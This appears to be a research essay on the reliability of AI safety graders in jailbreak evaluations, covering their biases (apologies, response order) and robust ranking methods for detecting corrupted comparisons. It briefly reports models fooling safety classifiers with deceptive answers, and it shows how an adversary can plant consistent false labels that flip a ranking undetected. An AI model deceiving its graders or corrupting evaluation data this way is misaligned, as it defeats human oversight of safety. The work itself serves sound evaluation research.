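A grader can be accurate overall and still misestimate the rate of harmful responses because it does poorly on contested ones. Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses and a first grader flags 1,000 of them, of which 220 are harmful. The other 9,000 are all harmless. A second grader labels those 9,000 correctly, but among the flagged responses it is right on only 55% of the harmful ones and 55% of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, but it marks 472 responses as harmful, 121 correctly and 351 wrongly, so it reports a rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 2.2%.

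The distortion grows when an evaluator counts an attack as successful if the grader flags any one of many responses. Chouldechova and colleagues' calculation for rare harmful responses also works for rare mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, and its errors are independent, then 10,000 harmless responses produce at least one false success with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

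False positives from the grader inflate the measured success rate of Best-of-N more than that of other attacks. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the grader's precision. This correction is rough because it ignores successes that the grader missed.

One recommendation is to collect several flagged responses to a request before concluding that the attack worked. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful and each is an independent draw, a set of ten contains at least one harmful response 92% of the time. However, a grader that misinterprets a request may wrongly flag every response to it, in which case ten flags provide little more evidence than one.

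### When the graders agree and are wrong

Consulting more graders didn't solve the problem. Even the average of several graders' scores had no clear relationship to the human ratings. Schwinn and colleagues also measured how far the graders agreed on each response, using

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of graders that call the response harmful. With four graders, $S$ is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one and 0 if they split evenly. On several of the 100 requests the graders were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

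In another test, the graders' mistakes overlapped. Three of the graders were right on 51% to 59% of all responses, but on only 17% to 30% of those that the other graders had all got wrong. If those responses were merely difficult, one would expect accuracy to fall towards 50%, so a figure well below that means the graders are making the same mistake.

Restricting the evaluation to the 41 requests that the graders judged most accurately raised their accuracy from 57% on all 100 requests (the paper gives 53% elsewhere) to 70%. Some of this gain is automatic, because Schwinn and colleagues used the graders' accuracy to choose the 41. A benchmark made only of easily judged requests would also tend to leave out subtler harms.

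### Stronger graders

Frontier models may well do better, but fewer tests compare them with human labels. Schwinn and colleagues excluded proprietary models partly because providers often suspended accounts that submitted harmful text for judgement. Graders may also refuse to grade such text, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) runs its prompted graders on an uncensored model.

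The most encouraging result comes from *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded five models' responses to reworded harmful requests. A person who couldn't see Claude's labels also judged 185 of the responses, which were in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two. The person and Claude agreed closely on whether a response gave usable harmful content (Cohen's kappa was 0.86). However, this result rests on one person's labels, and rewording a request probably distorts the output less than an attack such as GCG does.

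*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports lower agreement on a sample that deliberately included many responses that automatic graders had disagreed on. Two raters read 240 responses and reached a clear verdict on 132. GPT-4o matched 103 of these verdicts (78%) and Llama Guard matched 102. As with the StrongREJECT filter, choosing disputed cases lowers the measured accuracy, so the 78% is not an estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary output.

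The raters considered the other 108 responses ambiguous or only partly harmful. For these, the reported rate depends more on how partial successes are counted than on the grader's skill. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* counts a response as a success if people called it "partially successful". An evaluator who counted such responses as failures would report a lower rate from the same labels.

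Newer specialised graders also disagree with one another. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard gave attack success rates about 30% apart for two target models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. Either at least one grader is badly wrong on those responses, or the two graders apply different definitions of harm.

A grader may also favour models from its own family. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses safe, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe and GPT-4o rated only 18% safe. This is consistent with favouritism, but the audit covered only 150 responses in total. If 50 of them came from Gemini 3 Pro, the two graders' totals for that model differ by only four responses.

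### Apologies and the order of the answers

Features unrelated to safety also affect graders' judgments. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) measured this effect in 11 models from five families. The graders chose the safer of two responses, or called a tie, on 2,303 pairs covering misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material.

The researchers then altered the responses without making them any safer. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the model writes them. The altered response opens with an apology for being unable to help, then gives the same tweets.

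Two tests measured how adding an apology to a response affects a model grader's judgment. In the first, the grader compared a response with a copy that had an apology added, so the right answer was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the percentage it lost. The second test, which is closer to real use, added apologies to all of one model's responses and measured how far its win rate against another model moved. The study also measured the effect of swapping the order of the two responses, and how much win rates changed when the same comparisons were run again.

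| Grader | Apologetic copy against original (net wins, %) | Win-rate shift from apology (points) | Win-rate shift from order (points; positive favours the first response) | Win-rate change on rerun (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | −23 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 | 0.2 |
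| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −16 | 0.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | −1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −12 | 0.0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 | 0.2 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 0.6 |

When two responses were identical except for an apology, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic one almost every time. The effect is smaller when the responses differ in substance, but a 15-point shift can still exceed the gap between the models an evaluator is trying to rank. Other changes had smaller effects. Lengthening a response without changing its meaning moved win rates by at most 2 points, and adding a made-up source lowered them by up to 8.

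The apology effect probably arises because models often apologise when they refuse, so apologies and safe responses tend to occur together. A grader that has learned to detect apologies can match human labels without detecting harm, so agreement with people is a poor test for this weakness. Llama 3 70B agreed with the human majority 71% of the time, more than any other single grader, and its judgments strongly favoured apologies. Apologies had almost no effect on Command R Plus, which agreed with the majority only 62% of the time.

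These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current graders. Both tests are easy to repeat on a new model and need no human labels.

### Why these errors do not average out

A random error is as likely to help a model as to hurt it, so it tends to cancel over many comparisons. A bias pushes the same way each time. If every comparison has the same bias $b$ and an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of an average over $n$ comparisons is

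$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Collecting more comparisons reduces only the second term.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's results show that a grader's bias can be much larger than its random error. When they reran the same comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict on 5.7% of them, more than any other grader. Most of those changes cancelled out, so win rates moved by only half a point, whereas an apology in a response moved them by 15 points. Sampling error is also small. If two evenly matched models are compared 2,303 times, the standard error of the win rate is about one point. Ten times as many comparisons would cut it to a third of a point but would not reduce the 15-point bias.

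Clearer instructions may not remove a grader's bias. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on altered safety policies. One policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. On a set of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies required changing over 15% of the labels, but the graders changed only about 5%. The graders did about as well without the standard policy in the prompt as with it.

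The graders followed the new rules more closely when the task didn't look like a safety judgement. When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but renamed the categories "1" and "2", the graders changed their labels more than twice as often as under the original names. This suggests that the models learned a boundary between safe and unsafe in training and still apply it when the instructions differ. An evaluator with an unusual policy may therefore get labels that reflect a frontier developer's policy instead.

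A panel of graders can reduce a bias if its members have opposite biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's best panel combined Llama 3 70B, which favours the first response, Claude 3 Sonnet, which favours the second, and Command R Plus. It was more robust than most single graders, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected its verdicts. Several graders with the same bias can be little better than one. Nine of the 11 graders clearly favoured apologies in the first test, so a panel chosen without regard to this bias would probably favour them too.

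Order bias has a simpler remedy, which is to have the grader judge each pair twice, once in each order. If the two responses are equally safe, each wins half the time and the bias cancels. The bias still wastes information, because if a grader always picks the first response, its choices contain no information about either one.

An apology stays with the response whatever the order, so swapping can't remove its effect. In the Bradley-Terry model, suppose the grader adds $b$ to the log score of any response that opens with an apology. Let $a_i$ be 1 if response $i$ does so and 0 if it doesn't. Then

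$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(u_i + b a_i) - (u_j + b a_j)]}}.$$

This is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with $u_i + b a_i$ in place of the true log score $u_i$. If the grader prefers the apologetic one of two equally safe responses 65% of the time instead of 50%, then $b \approx 0.62$ and that response's score $w$ is nearly twice the other's. The model fits these labels as well as it would fit honest ones, and the bias creates no extra inconsistent cycles, just as the attacker who controlled all of C's comparisons created none. The model under evaluation can also mislead its grader. Schwinn and colleagues cite work by Panfilov and colleagues in which models fooled safety classifiers with deceptive, harmful-sounding answers.

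## Finding outlying comparisons with sparse regression

A bias that all labels share, like the preference for apologies, leaves comparisons consistent with one another, but an isolated wrong comparison usually contradicts the chains of correct comparisons that link the same two items. Statisticians can use these contradictions to find errors without reading the responses.

### A model with rare, large errors

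Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, developed a method of this kind for crowdsourced judgements of image and video quality, where some raters click at random. Nothing in it depends on pictures, so it applies just as well to harmfulness. Suppose rater $\alpha$ reports that response $i$ is more harmful than response $j$ by $y^{\alpha}_{ij}$. The model is

$$y^{\alpha}_{ij} = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \varepsilon^{\alpha}_{ij} + \gamma^{\alpha}_{ij},$$

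where $\theta_i$ is the true score of response $i$, $\varepsilon$ is a small random noise present in every comparison, and $\gamma$ is a gross error. Most of the $\gamma$ are zero, and the rest are much larger than the noise.

If every $\gamma$ is zero, ordinary least squares is the natural way to estimate the scores. With gross errors included, the model has one score per response and one possible error per comparison, which is more unknowns than observations. It could then fit any data perfectly by treating every comparison that doesn't match the scores as an error. The problem is solvable only if we assume that gross errors are rare, meaning that $\gamma$ is sparse.

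### The part that scores can explain and the part they cannot

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* calls the least-squares fit HodgeRank. The Hodge decomposition splits the reported margins into a ranking part, which scores can explain, and a cyclic part, which they cannot.

In this example, four responses, A to D, have true harmfulness 3, 2, 1 and 0. Raters report five of the six pairwise differences correctly, but someone flips the sixth, A minus D, from 3 to −3.

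| Comparison | True margin | Reported margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part (residual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A − C | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A − D | 3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| B − C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B − D | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C − D | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

When every pair has one comparison, an item's least-squares score is the sum of its margins over the others, divided by the number of items. The centred scores here are 0, 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The most harmful response ties with the least harmful, and B scores as more harmful than both.

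The flipped comparison has a residual of 3 in size, and no other residual exceeds 1.5. The triangles point to the same culprit. For any three items, the sum

$$y_{ij} + y_{jk} + y_{ki}$$

is zero if the margins agree with one another. It is 6 for the triangles ABD and ACD, and 0 for ABC and BCD. Only A − D belongs to both of the inconsistent triangles. Without that comparison, the other five margins fit exactly, and least squares returns the true scores (1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 after centring).

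The flip is an error of −6, which lowers A's score by 1.5 and raises D's by 1.5. That change looks exactly like a real difference in harmfulness, so corruption is visible only in the residuals, which are the cyclic part.

An error stands out more clearly when there are more items. If every pair of $n$ items is compared once and one comparison has an error $e$, that comparison's residual is $e(1-2/n)$ and the largest of the others is $e/n$, so the wrong comparison stands out by a factor of $n-2$. This factor is 2 with four items, as in the table, and 14 with 16 items. With three items it is 1, which is why we couldn't tell which comparison was wrong in the earlier triangle with margins 1, 1 and 5.

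When some pairs are missing, inconsistency can also occur in longer loops. Suppose raters compare four responses only in a ring, and put each one ahead of the next by 1. There are no triangles to check, yet the margins around the ring add up to 4 instead of 0. This is called harmonic inconsistency, and *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* treats it as more serious than inconsistency within triangles. If nearly all the inconsistency is within triangles, the order of closely ranked items is doubtful, but items ranked far apart are probably in the right order.

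The larger the cyclic part, the less the ranking can be trusted, though some cycles are genuine and not errors. HodgeRank is still used for language models, for example in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026). With model graders, the cyclic part is unlikely to be zero because their pairwise preferences are often inconsistent (*Can LLMs Rank?*, 2026).

### From Huber's loss to a list of suspects

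Non-zero residuals do not identify the errors on their own, because correct comparisons can have them too. In the example, five of the six residuals are non-zero, although only one comparison is wrong. When there are several errors, each one also changes the residuals of the correct comparisons around it. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (2025) makes the related point that HodgeRank's residuals need a threshold before they can identify a particular pair as conflicting.

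Xu and colleagues instead look for a small set of errors that would account for the residuals. They choose the scores and the errors together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum \bigl(y^{\alpha}_{ij} - (\theta_i - \theta_j) - \gamma^{\alpha}_{ij}\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum |\gamma^{\alpha}_{ij}|.$$

The second term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the absolute size of each estimated error, which makes most of the estimated errors exactly zero. Regression with this penalty is called the LASSO.

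The same scores come from a much older method, the statistician Peter Huber's robust regression. To see why, hold the scores fixed and let $r$ be a comparison's residual before any correction. If $|r| \le \lambda$, the cheapest choice is $\gamma = 0$. If $|r|$ is larger, the cheapest choice is a correction that leaves a residual of exactly $\lambda$. Substituting these choices gives the cost of each comparison:

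$$\rho_\lambda(r) = \begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r| \le \lambda,\\ \lambda|r| - \lambda^2/2 & \text{if } |r| > \lambda.\end{cases}$$

This is Huber's loss, which is why the combined method is called Huber-LASSO. A comparison's influence on the scores grows with its residual until the residual reaches $\lambda$ and then stays constant, whereas under least squares it would keep growing.

An evaluator can list suspicious comparisons by starting with a very high $\lambda$, where every $\gamma$ is zero, and lowering it. Comparisons then enter one by one as their $\gamma$ becomes nonzero, roughly in order of how suspicious they are. In the four-response example, A − D enters when $\lambda$ falls to 3. Below that point, its estimated error is $-(6-2\lambda)$ and no other residual exceeds $\lambda/2$, so no other comparison enters.

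The LASSO also underestimates the size of the error. At $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives an estimated error of −4 when the true error is −6, so a third of the error still affects the scores, and A and D come out 2 points apart instead of 3. Xu and colleagues remove this bias by using the LASSO only to find the suspect comparisons. They then drop those comparisons and refit by ordinary least squares, which gives the exact answer in the example.

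Choosing where to stop is harder. The usual approach, cross-validation, tests the fit on held-back data. It works badly here because each comparison has its own error term, and holding back the comparison discards all the information about that term. Xu and colleagues tried holding back random mixtures of comparisons instead, but this could also fail when errors were numerous and small. They advise inspecting the order in which comparisons enter, or dropping a fixed share, such as the first 5%. Dropping a fixed share flags comparisons even in a dataset with no errors, so the share doesn't estimate how much of the data is corrupted.

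The method uses only the comparisons. *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* (2015) extends it to use features of the items too, which could help when each item appears in few comparisons.

### Linearized Bregman Iteration for large datasets

Computing the whole LASSO path is slow with hundreds of thousands of comparisons because each one adds an unknown. Xu and colleagues therefore also use Linearized Bregman Iteration, which needs only simple repeated updates.

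Let $P$ be the matrix that turns reported margins into least-squares residuals. Each comparison gets a running total $z$, which starts at zero, as does its estimated error $\gamma$. Each step makes two updates:

$$z \leftarrow z + \Delta t \cdot P(y - \gamma), \qquad \gamma \leftarrow \kappa \cdot \text{shrink}(z).$$

The first adds a small fraction $\Delta t$ of the current residual to the total. In the second, "shrink" moves a number toward zero by 1, or sets it to zero if it is already within 1 of zero. A comparison's estimated error therefore stays at zero until its total exceeds 1 in absolute value. Because $\kappa$ is large, the estimate can then grow quickly.

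In the example, the total for A − D grows at a rate of 3 per unit of time and passes 1 at time 1/3, when the totals growing at 1.5 have reached only 0.5. The estimated error for A − D then quickly moves to nearly −6, the residuals fall to almost zero, and the other totals stop growing. The LASSO estimate could reach −6 only as $\lambda$ fell to zero, but this procedure gets close to −6 almost as soon as it identifies the comparison.

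Time corresponds to $1/\lambda$, so A − D, which entered the LASSO path at $\lambda = 3$, enters here at time 1/3. With noisy data the user has to stop early, because correct comparisons will eventually pass the threshold too.

In a large test, Xu and colleagues reconstructed an image of 29,322 pixels from 346,737 reported differences in brightness between nearby pixels. A tenth of the differences contained gross errors. None of the LASSO packages they used could handle the problem. Linearized Bregman Iteration reduced the mean squared error from 1.66% under least squares to 0.17%.

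### Dropping the comparisons that fit worst

Another way to avoid the LASSO's bias is to stop estimating the size of the errors and simply leave out the worst comparisons. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE*, do this with least trimmed squares. For $N$ comparisons of which at most $K$ are to be dropped, they minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \Lambda_k \bigl(y_k - (s_{i_k} - s_{j_k})\bigr)^2, \qquad \Lambda_k \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_k \Lambda_k \ge N-K,$$

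where $i_k$ and $j_k$ are the two items in comparison $k$ and the $s$ are their scores. A comparison counts fully if its $\Lambda$ is 1 and not at all if it is 0.

Trying every set of $K$ comparisons would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between fitting scores to the comparisons it is keeping and dropping the $K$ comparisons with the largest residuals under those scores. It stops when it returns to a set it has already tried. The result may not be the best set, because a bad first fit can make correct comparisons look wrong.

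With $K=1$, the algorithm takes one round on the four-response example. It drops A − D, which has the largest residual, and the remaining comparisons fit perfectly. With $K=2$, it also drops a correct comparison, but the remaining four still give the true scores. Setting $K$ somewhat too high therefore discards some correct data and produces some false flags, while setting it too low leaves wrong comparisons in the fit.

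For yes/no comparisons, the 2017 paper adds a way to estimate $K$. The algorithm counts the labels that contradict the current order, but at first drops only 75% of that number. It then refits and raises the number dropped by 3% each round until it equals the count of contradictions. With these settings, it needs at most 11 rounds.

In simulations, this adaptive version was about 3 to 8 times as fast as the LASSO and had better precision and recall in almost all cases, even though the LASSO was given the true number of errors. The version with a fixed $K$ performed about as well as the LASSO and was roughly 26 to 82 times as fast.

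### When the method finds exactly the right comparisons

Xu and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, Huber-LASSO flags every corrupted comparison and no others. Let $S$ be the set of corrupted comparisons and $S^c$ the set of correct ones. $P_{SS}$ is the block of $P$ for the corrupted comparisons, and $P_{S^cS}$ describes how their errors affect the residuals of the correct ones.

The first condition is that no combination of errors on the corrupted comparisons can pass for a change in scores. The smallest eigenvalue of the block must be positive:

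$$\Lambda_{\min}(P_{SS}) > 0.$$

It fails if an attacker controls every comparison between one group of items and the rest.

The second condition limits the spillover, so that no correct comparison looks as suspicious as the corrupted ones. For some $\eta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\bigl\|P_{S^cS}\,P_{SS}^{-1}\bigr\|_\infty \le 1-\eta,$$

where the norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. In the four-response example the left side is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the condition holds. In the three-item example it is 1, and the condition fails.

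The third condition is that every gross error is large enough to stand out from the noise:

$$\min_{k \in S} |\gamma_k| > \lambda\left(\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{p\,\Lambda_{\min}(P_{SS})}} + \bigl\|P_{SS}^{-1}\bigr\|_\infty\right), \qquad \lambda \ge \frac{2\sigma}{\eta}\sqrt{p \log m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ordinary noise, and $p$ is the largest diagonal entry of $P$ among the correct comparisons, which is at most 1.

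With probability at least $1 - 2/m$, the method makes no false flags if the first two conditions hold, and it also misses no errors if the third holds. If the second condition fails, the chance of avoiding false flags falls below one half. If the third fails, the chance of finding exactly the right set also falls below one half.

With 1,000 comparisons, $\eta = 0.5$ and a large, well-connected graph in which $P_{SS}$ is close to the identity matrix, an error must be nearly 16 times the noise for the guarantee to cover it. If honest margins vary by 0.1 points, the guarantee covers errors of about 1.6 points or more. A flip produces an error of twice the true gap, so the guarantee covers flips only between responses at least 0.8 points apart.

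The second condition is easy to satisfy in large random comparison graphs, according to Xu and colleagues. Nobody can check it directly for a real dataset, because that requires knowing which comparisons are corrupted.

The 2017 paper proves a similar result for a close relative of its trimming algorithm, but such guarantees are cautious. In the paper's example, which has ten items and one comparison per pair, the proof requires a certain quantity to be below 0.5, and one error gives 0.4. The same formula gives 0.7 for two errors, so the proof covers one error in 45 comparisons but not two. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the affected comparisons all involve the same item.

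### Simulations with random flips

The method finds randomly placed errors far better than these guarantees suggest. Xu and colleagues simulated 16 items in a random order, generated comparisons between random pairs and reversed some of them at random. They measured how well the order of entry into the LASSO path separated the flipped comparisons from the rest. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a flipped comparison enters before a correct one, averaged over 20 runs.

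| Share flipped | AUC with 1,000 comparisons | AUC with 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 15% | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 25% | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| 35% | 0.962 | 0.994 |
| 40% | 0.903 | 0.984 |
| 45% | 0.782 | 0.933 |
| 50% | 0.503 | 0.501 |

Linearized Bregman Iteration gave nearly the same figures. When 50% of labels are flipped, no method can do better than chance, because flipped labels are as common as correct ones and the data contain no information about the original order. Below 50%, extra comparisons help a lot.

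These results depend on the flips being random. With 1,000 comparisons, each item appears in about 125. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, about 94 of those 125 are still right, so correct comparisons outnumber wrong ones for nearly every item. Flipping only the last-ranked item's 125 comparisons would corrupt 12.5% of the data, but it would move that item to first place without creating any inconsistent cycles.

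The simulation was also easy because the raters made no honest mistakes. Before the flips, every comparison followed the true order, even between neighbouring items. There were also about eight comparisons per pair, so other labels on the same pair outvoted most single flips. This can't happen in a safety dataset with only one label per pair.

### What the flags pick out in real data

Real datasets don't identify the true outliers, so Xu and colleagues inspected the flagged comparisons to see whether flagging them looked reasonable. One dataset contained the 1,230 games of a basketball season, with the point difference as the margin. The 13 most outlying games included four that the Atlanta Hawks lost by 32 to 41 points. After the researchers dropped the 13 games and refitted the model, the Hawks rose from 18th to 15th.

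Those scores were recorded correctly. An outlier is a comparison that fits badly with the others, not necessarily an error, and here the procedure improved a team's rank by discarding its worst real results. If the items were language models and the margins were differences in harmfulness, the same procedure could discard a model's rare but very dangerous answers. Flagged safety comparisons should therefore be reread before anyone deletes them.

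An example from image quality is more encouraging. Seven raters preferred image 10 to image 2, and four preferred image 2. After the most outlying 5% of comparisons were removed, image 2 ranked higher, mainly because of how the two images had done against others. Xu and colleagues then asked 20 more people to judge the pair carefully in a laboratory, and 80% preferred image 2. For this one pair, the indirect comparisons had given a better answer than the direct vote. The researchers explained that one image was blurred and the other had a blocky background, so the answer depended on where a rater looked. Some of the outvoted raters may therefore have judged carefully but by a different standard.

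### Yes/no comparisons

Most preference data record only which response is worse, not by how much. *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (Xu, Yan and Yao, 2014) models such a label as the sign of the score difference plus noise. Using least squares means coding the label as +1 or −1, and then even perfect labels fail to fit. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all three margins are 1, although the first two imply that the third should be 2. Three consistent labels are therefore always off by 1, while three that form a cycle, with C beating A instead, are off by 3.

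A flip between distant items can still stand out. In the four-response example with yes/no labels, reversing A against D gives that comparison a residual of magnitude 1.5, while no other residual exceeds 1 in magnitude. Xu and colleagues suggest setting $\lambda = 1$ for this kind of data, which flags only the A–D comparison.

A flip between neighbours is much harder to detect. Suppose the only wrong label puts C above B. The six labels then fit the order A, C, B, D perfectly, so no calculation can find the error. If raters had given margins, changing B − C from 1 to −1 would have left a residual of 1 on that comparison and at most 0.5 on the others. A flip between neighbours also does less damage because it only swaps two similar items, but the swap still matters if an evaluator wants to rank those two models.

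Near-ties cause the opposite problem by making honest labels look like errors. If two responses are equally harmful, honest raters will split about evenly, and roughly half of their labels will contradict whichever order the method estimates. In one set of 16 videos with 3,840 yes/no comparisons, the adaptive trimming algorithm flagged 716, or 19%. The vote on one pair was 17 to 15, which gives little reason to suspect the raters on either side. The adaptive algorithm flagged the 15 minority votes, while the LASSO and the other trimming methods flagged the 17 majority votes.

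A more natural model for yes/no data puts the gross error inside the Bradley-Terry formula. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do this for the preference labels used to train language models. With $u$ as the log score, as before, the probability that $i$ beats $j$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j+\delta)}},$$

with a LASSO penalty on $\delta$. If the recorded winner is $i$, the best correction for given scores is

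$$\delta = \max\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - (u_i - u_j),\ 0\}.$$

The method corrects a label only if the fitted scores gave that outcome a probability below $1-\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.9$, it leaves alone every outcome with a probability of at least 10%. That protects honest votes on near-ties, but the method also misses any flipped labels on near-ties.

Bukharin and colleagues' bound on the error in the scores includes a term proportional to the share of corrupted labels. This term vanishes only if that share shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the share doesn't shrink in real preference data, since collecting more labels doesn't make raters more accurate. They use a penalty that stops growing once an error is large enough, which avoids the LASSO's bias. In a simplified model, they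 prove that their method can find strongly contradicted flips even when a fixed share of labels is wrong.

They also show that no method can escape a basic limit. Suppose the log scores of two items are known exactly and differ by $d$, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. The lowest possible error rate in judging from that one label whether it was flipped is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

This is also the chance that the weaker item wins without a flipped label. It is 50% for a tie, 27% for a gap of $d=1$ and 5% for $d=3$. Identifying every flip in 10,000 comparisons would require gaps of roughly $\log(10{,}000) \approx 9.2$, at which the weaker item wins about once in 10,000 comparisons.

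The rarer flips are, the stronger the evidence needed to identify one. A label that contradicts the known scores is more likely to be a flip than an honest upset only if flips are more common than upsets. If 5% of labels are flipped, this requires the stronger item to win more than 95% of honest comparisons. If it wins 70%, only about 11% of the contradicting labels are flips, so discarding them all would remove about eight honest labels for each flipped one.

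## Recovering scores when an adversary chooses the corruption

Randomly flipped labels are fairly easy to find because they are rarely consistent with one another. An attacker can choose false labels that are consistent, and sparse regression may then flag a correct label instead.

The four responses from the earlier example show how few labels this takes. The true harmfulness scores of A, B, C and D are still 3, 2, 1 and 0. The attacker changes A − C from 2 to −2 and A − D from 3 to −1, and leaves the other four comparisons unchanged.

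| Comparison | True margin | Reported margin | Error under the true scores (3, 2, 1, 0) | Error under false scores (−1, 2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| A − C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| A − D | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| B − C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B − D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C − D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The false scores fit every comparison except the honest one between A and B. Their absolute errors add up to 4, compared with 8 for the true scores. A fit that minimises this sum therefore selects the false scores, flags the honest label as corrupted and ranks the most harmful response as the safest.

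Huber-LASSO and trimming make the same mistake. Under least squares, A − B has a residual of 2 and no other comparison has one above 1, so both methods flag A − B first. The spillover condition for Huber-LASSO fails because it requires a certain quantity to be below 1, and here that quantity is 2.

The attack works because both false labels imply the same wrong score for A, one point below D. Suppose the attacker had instead reported A − C as −2 and A − D as 7. With B, C and D at 2, 1 and 0, the three comparisons would have implied scores of 3, −1 and 7 for A. Minimizing absolute error would have given the median, 3, which is correct.

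### What the attacker can change

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) works out how much corruption of this kind any method can tolerate. In its model, raters first compare some of the pairs honestly, $L$ times each, which gives a win rate for each of those pairs. An attacker who knows these results and the true Bradley-Terry scores can then change a pair's win rate to any value, delete pairs or add new ones.

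The attacker corrupts whole pairs, so it controls all $L$ votes on each corrupted pair. Collecting more votes on every pair makes the win rates on uncorrupted pairs more precise, but it doesn't reduce the share of votes the attacker controls.

Their example extends the earlier attack, which corrupted all of one item's comparisons, to a group of two items. Five items have true scores in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 2 : 3, and three of the seven compared pairs link item 1 or 2 to one of the other items. The attacker rewrites the results for those three pairs so that the ratio appears to be 3.5 : 7 : 2 : 2 : 3. Item 1 rises from last place to second, item 2 takes first place, and all seven win rates fit the new scores exactly.

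### Honest pairs must outnumber corrupted ones across every cut

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this kind of attack sets the limit on recovery. Suppose there are so many repeats that honest win rates are exact. For a division of the items into a group $S$ and the rest, let $E_u(S)$ be the honest pairs that cross the cut and $E_a(S)$ the corrupted ones. The true scores are identifiable if and only if

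$$|E_u(S)| > |E_a(S)| \quad \text{for every cut.}$$

The true scores cannot be recovered if honest and corrupted pairs across a cut are equal in number. An attacker can multiply the scores of everything in $S$, one side of the cut, by some factor and rewrite half the crossing pairs to match. Pairs within either group fit both the true and the false scores, because the ratios within each group haven't changed. Half the crossing pairs fit the true scores and half fit the false ones. The same data could have arisen if the false scores were true and the attacker had rewritten the other half, so nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases. If the attacker controls more than half the crossing pairs, most of them can be made to fit the false scores.

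The other half of the proof shows that a strict majority on every cut is enough. Suppose two sets of scores, $w$ and $w'$, differ by more than a change of scale, and each fits a strict majority of the pairs across every cut. Two items are in the same class if $w$ and $w'$ agree on the ratio of their scores. There are at least two classes, since otherwise the two sets would differ only by scale. A pair that crosses the cut between one class and the remaining items can't fit both sets, because its two items would then be in the same class. The two sets therefore can't both fit a strict majority of the pairs across that cut. So only one set of scores, up to scale, can pass the test, and the true scores pass it because every honest pair fits them.

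The same argument works for margins, with differences in place of ratios. In the four-response example, three comparisons separate A from the rest and the attacker controls two of them, so the condition fails. When the attacker flipped only A − D, two of those three comparisons were uncorrupted and the condition held on every cut.

### Least absolute error works whenever the cut condition holds

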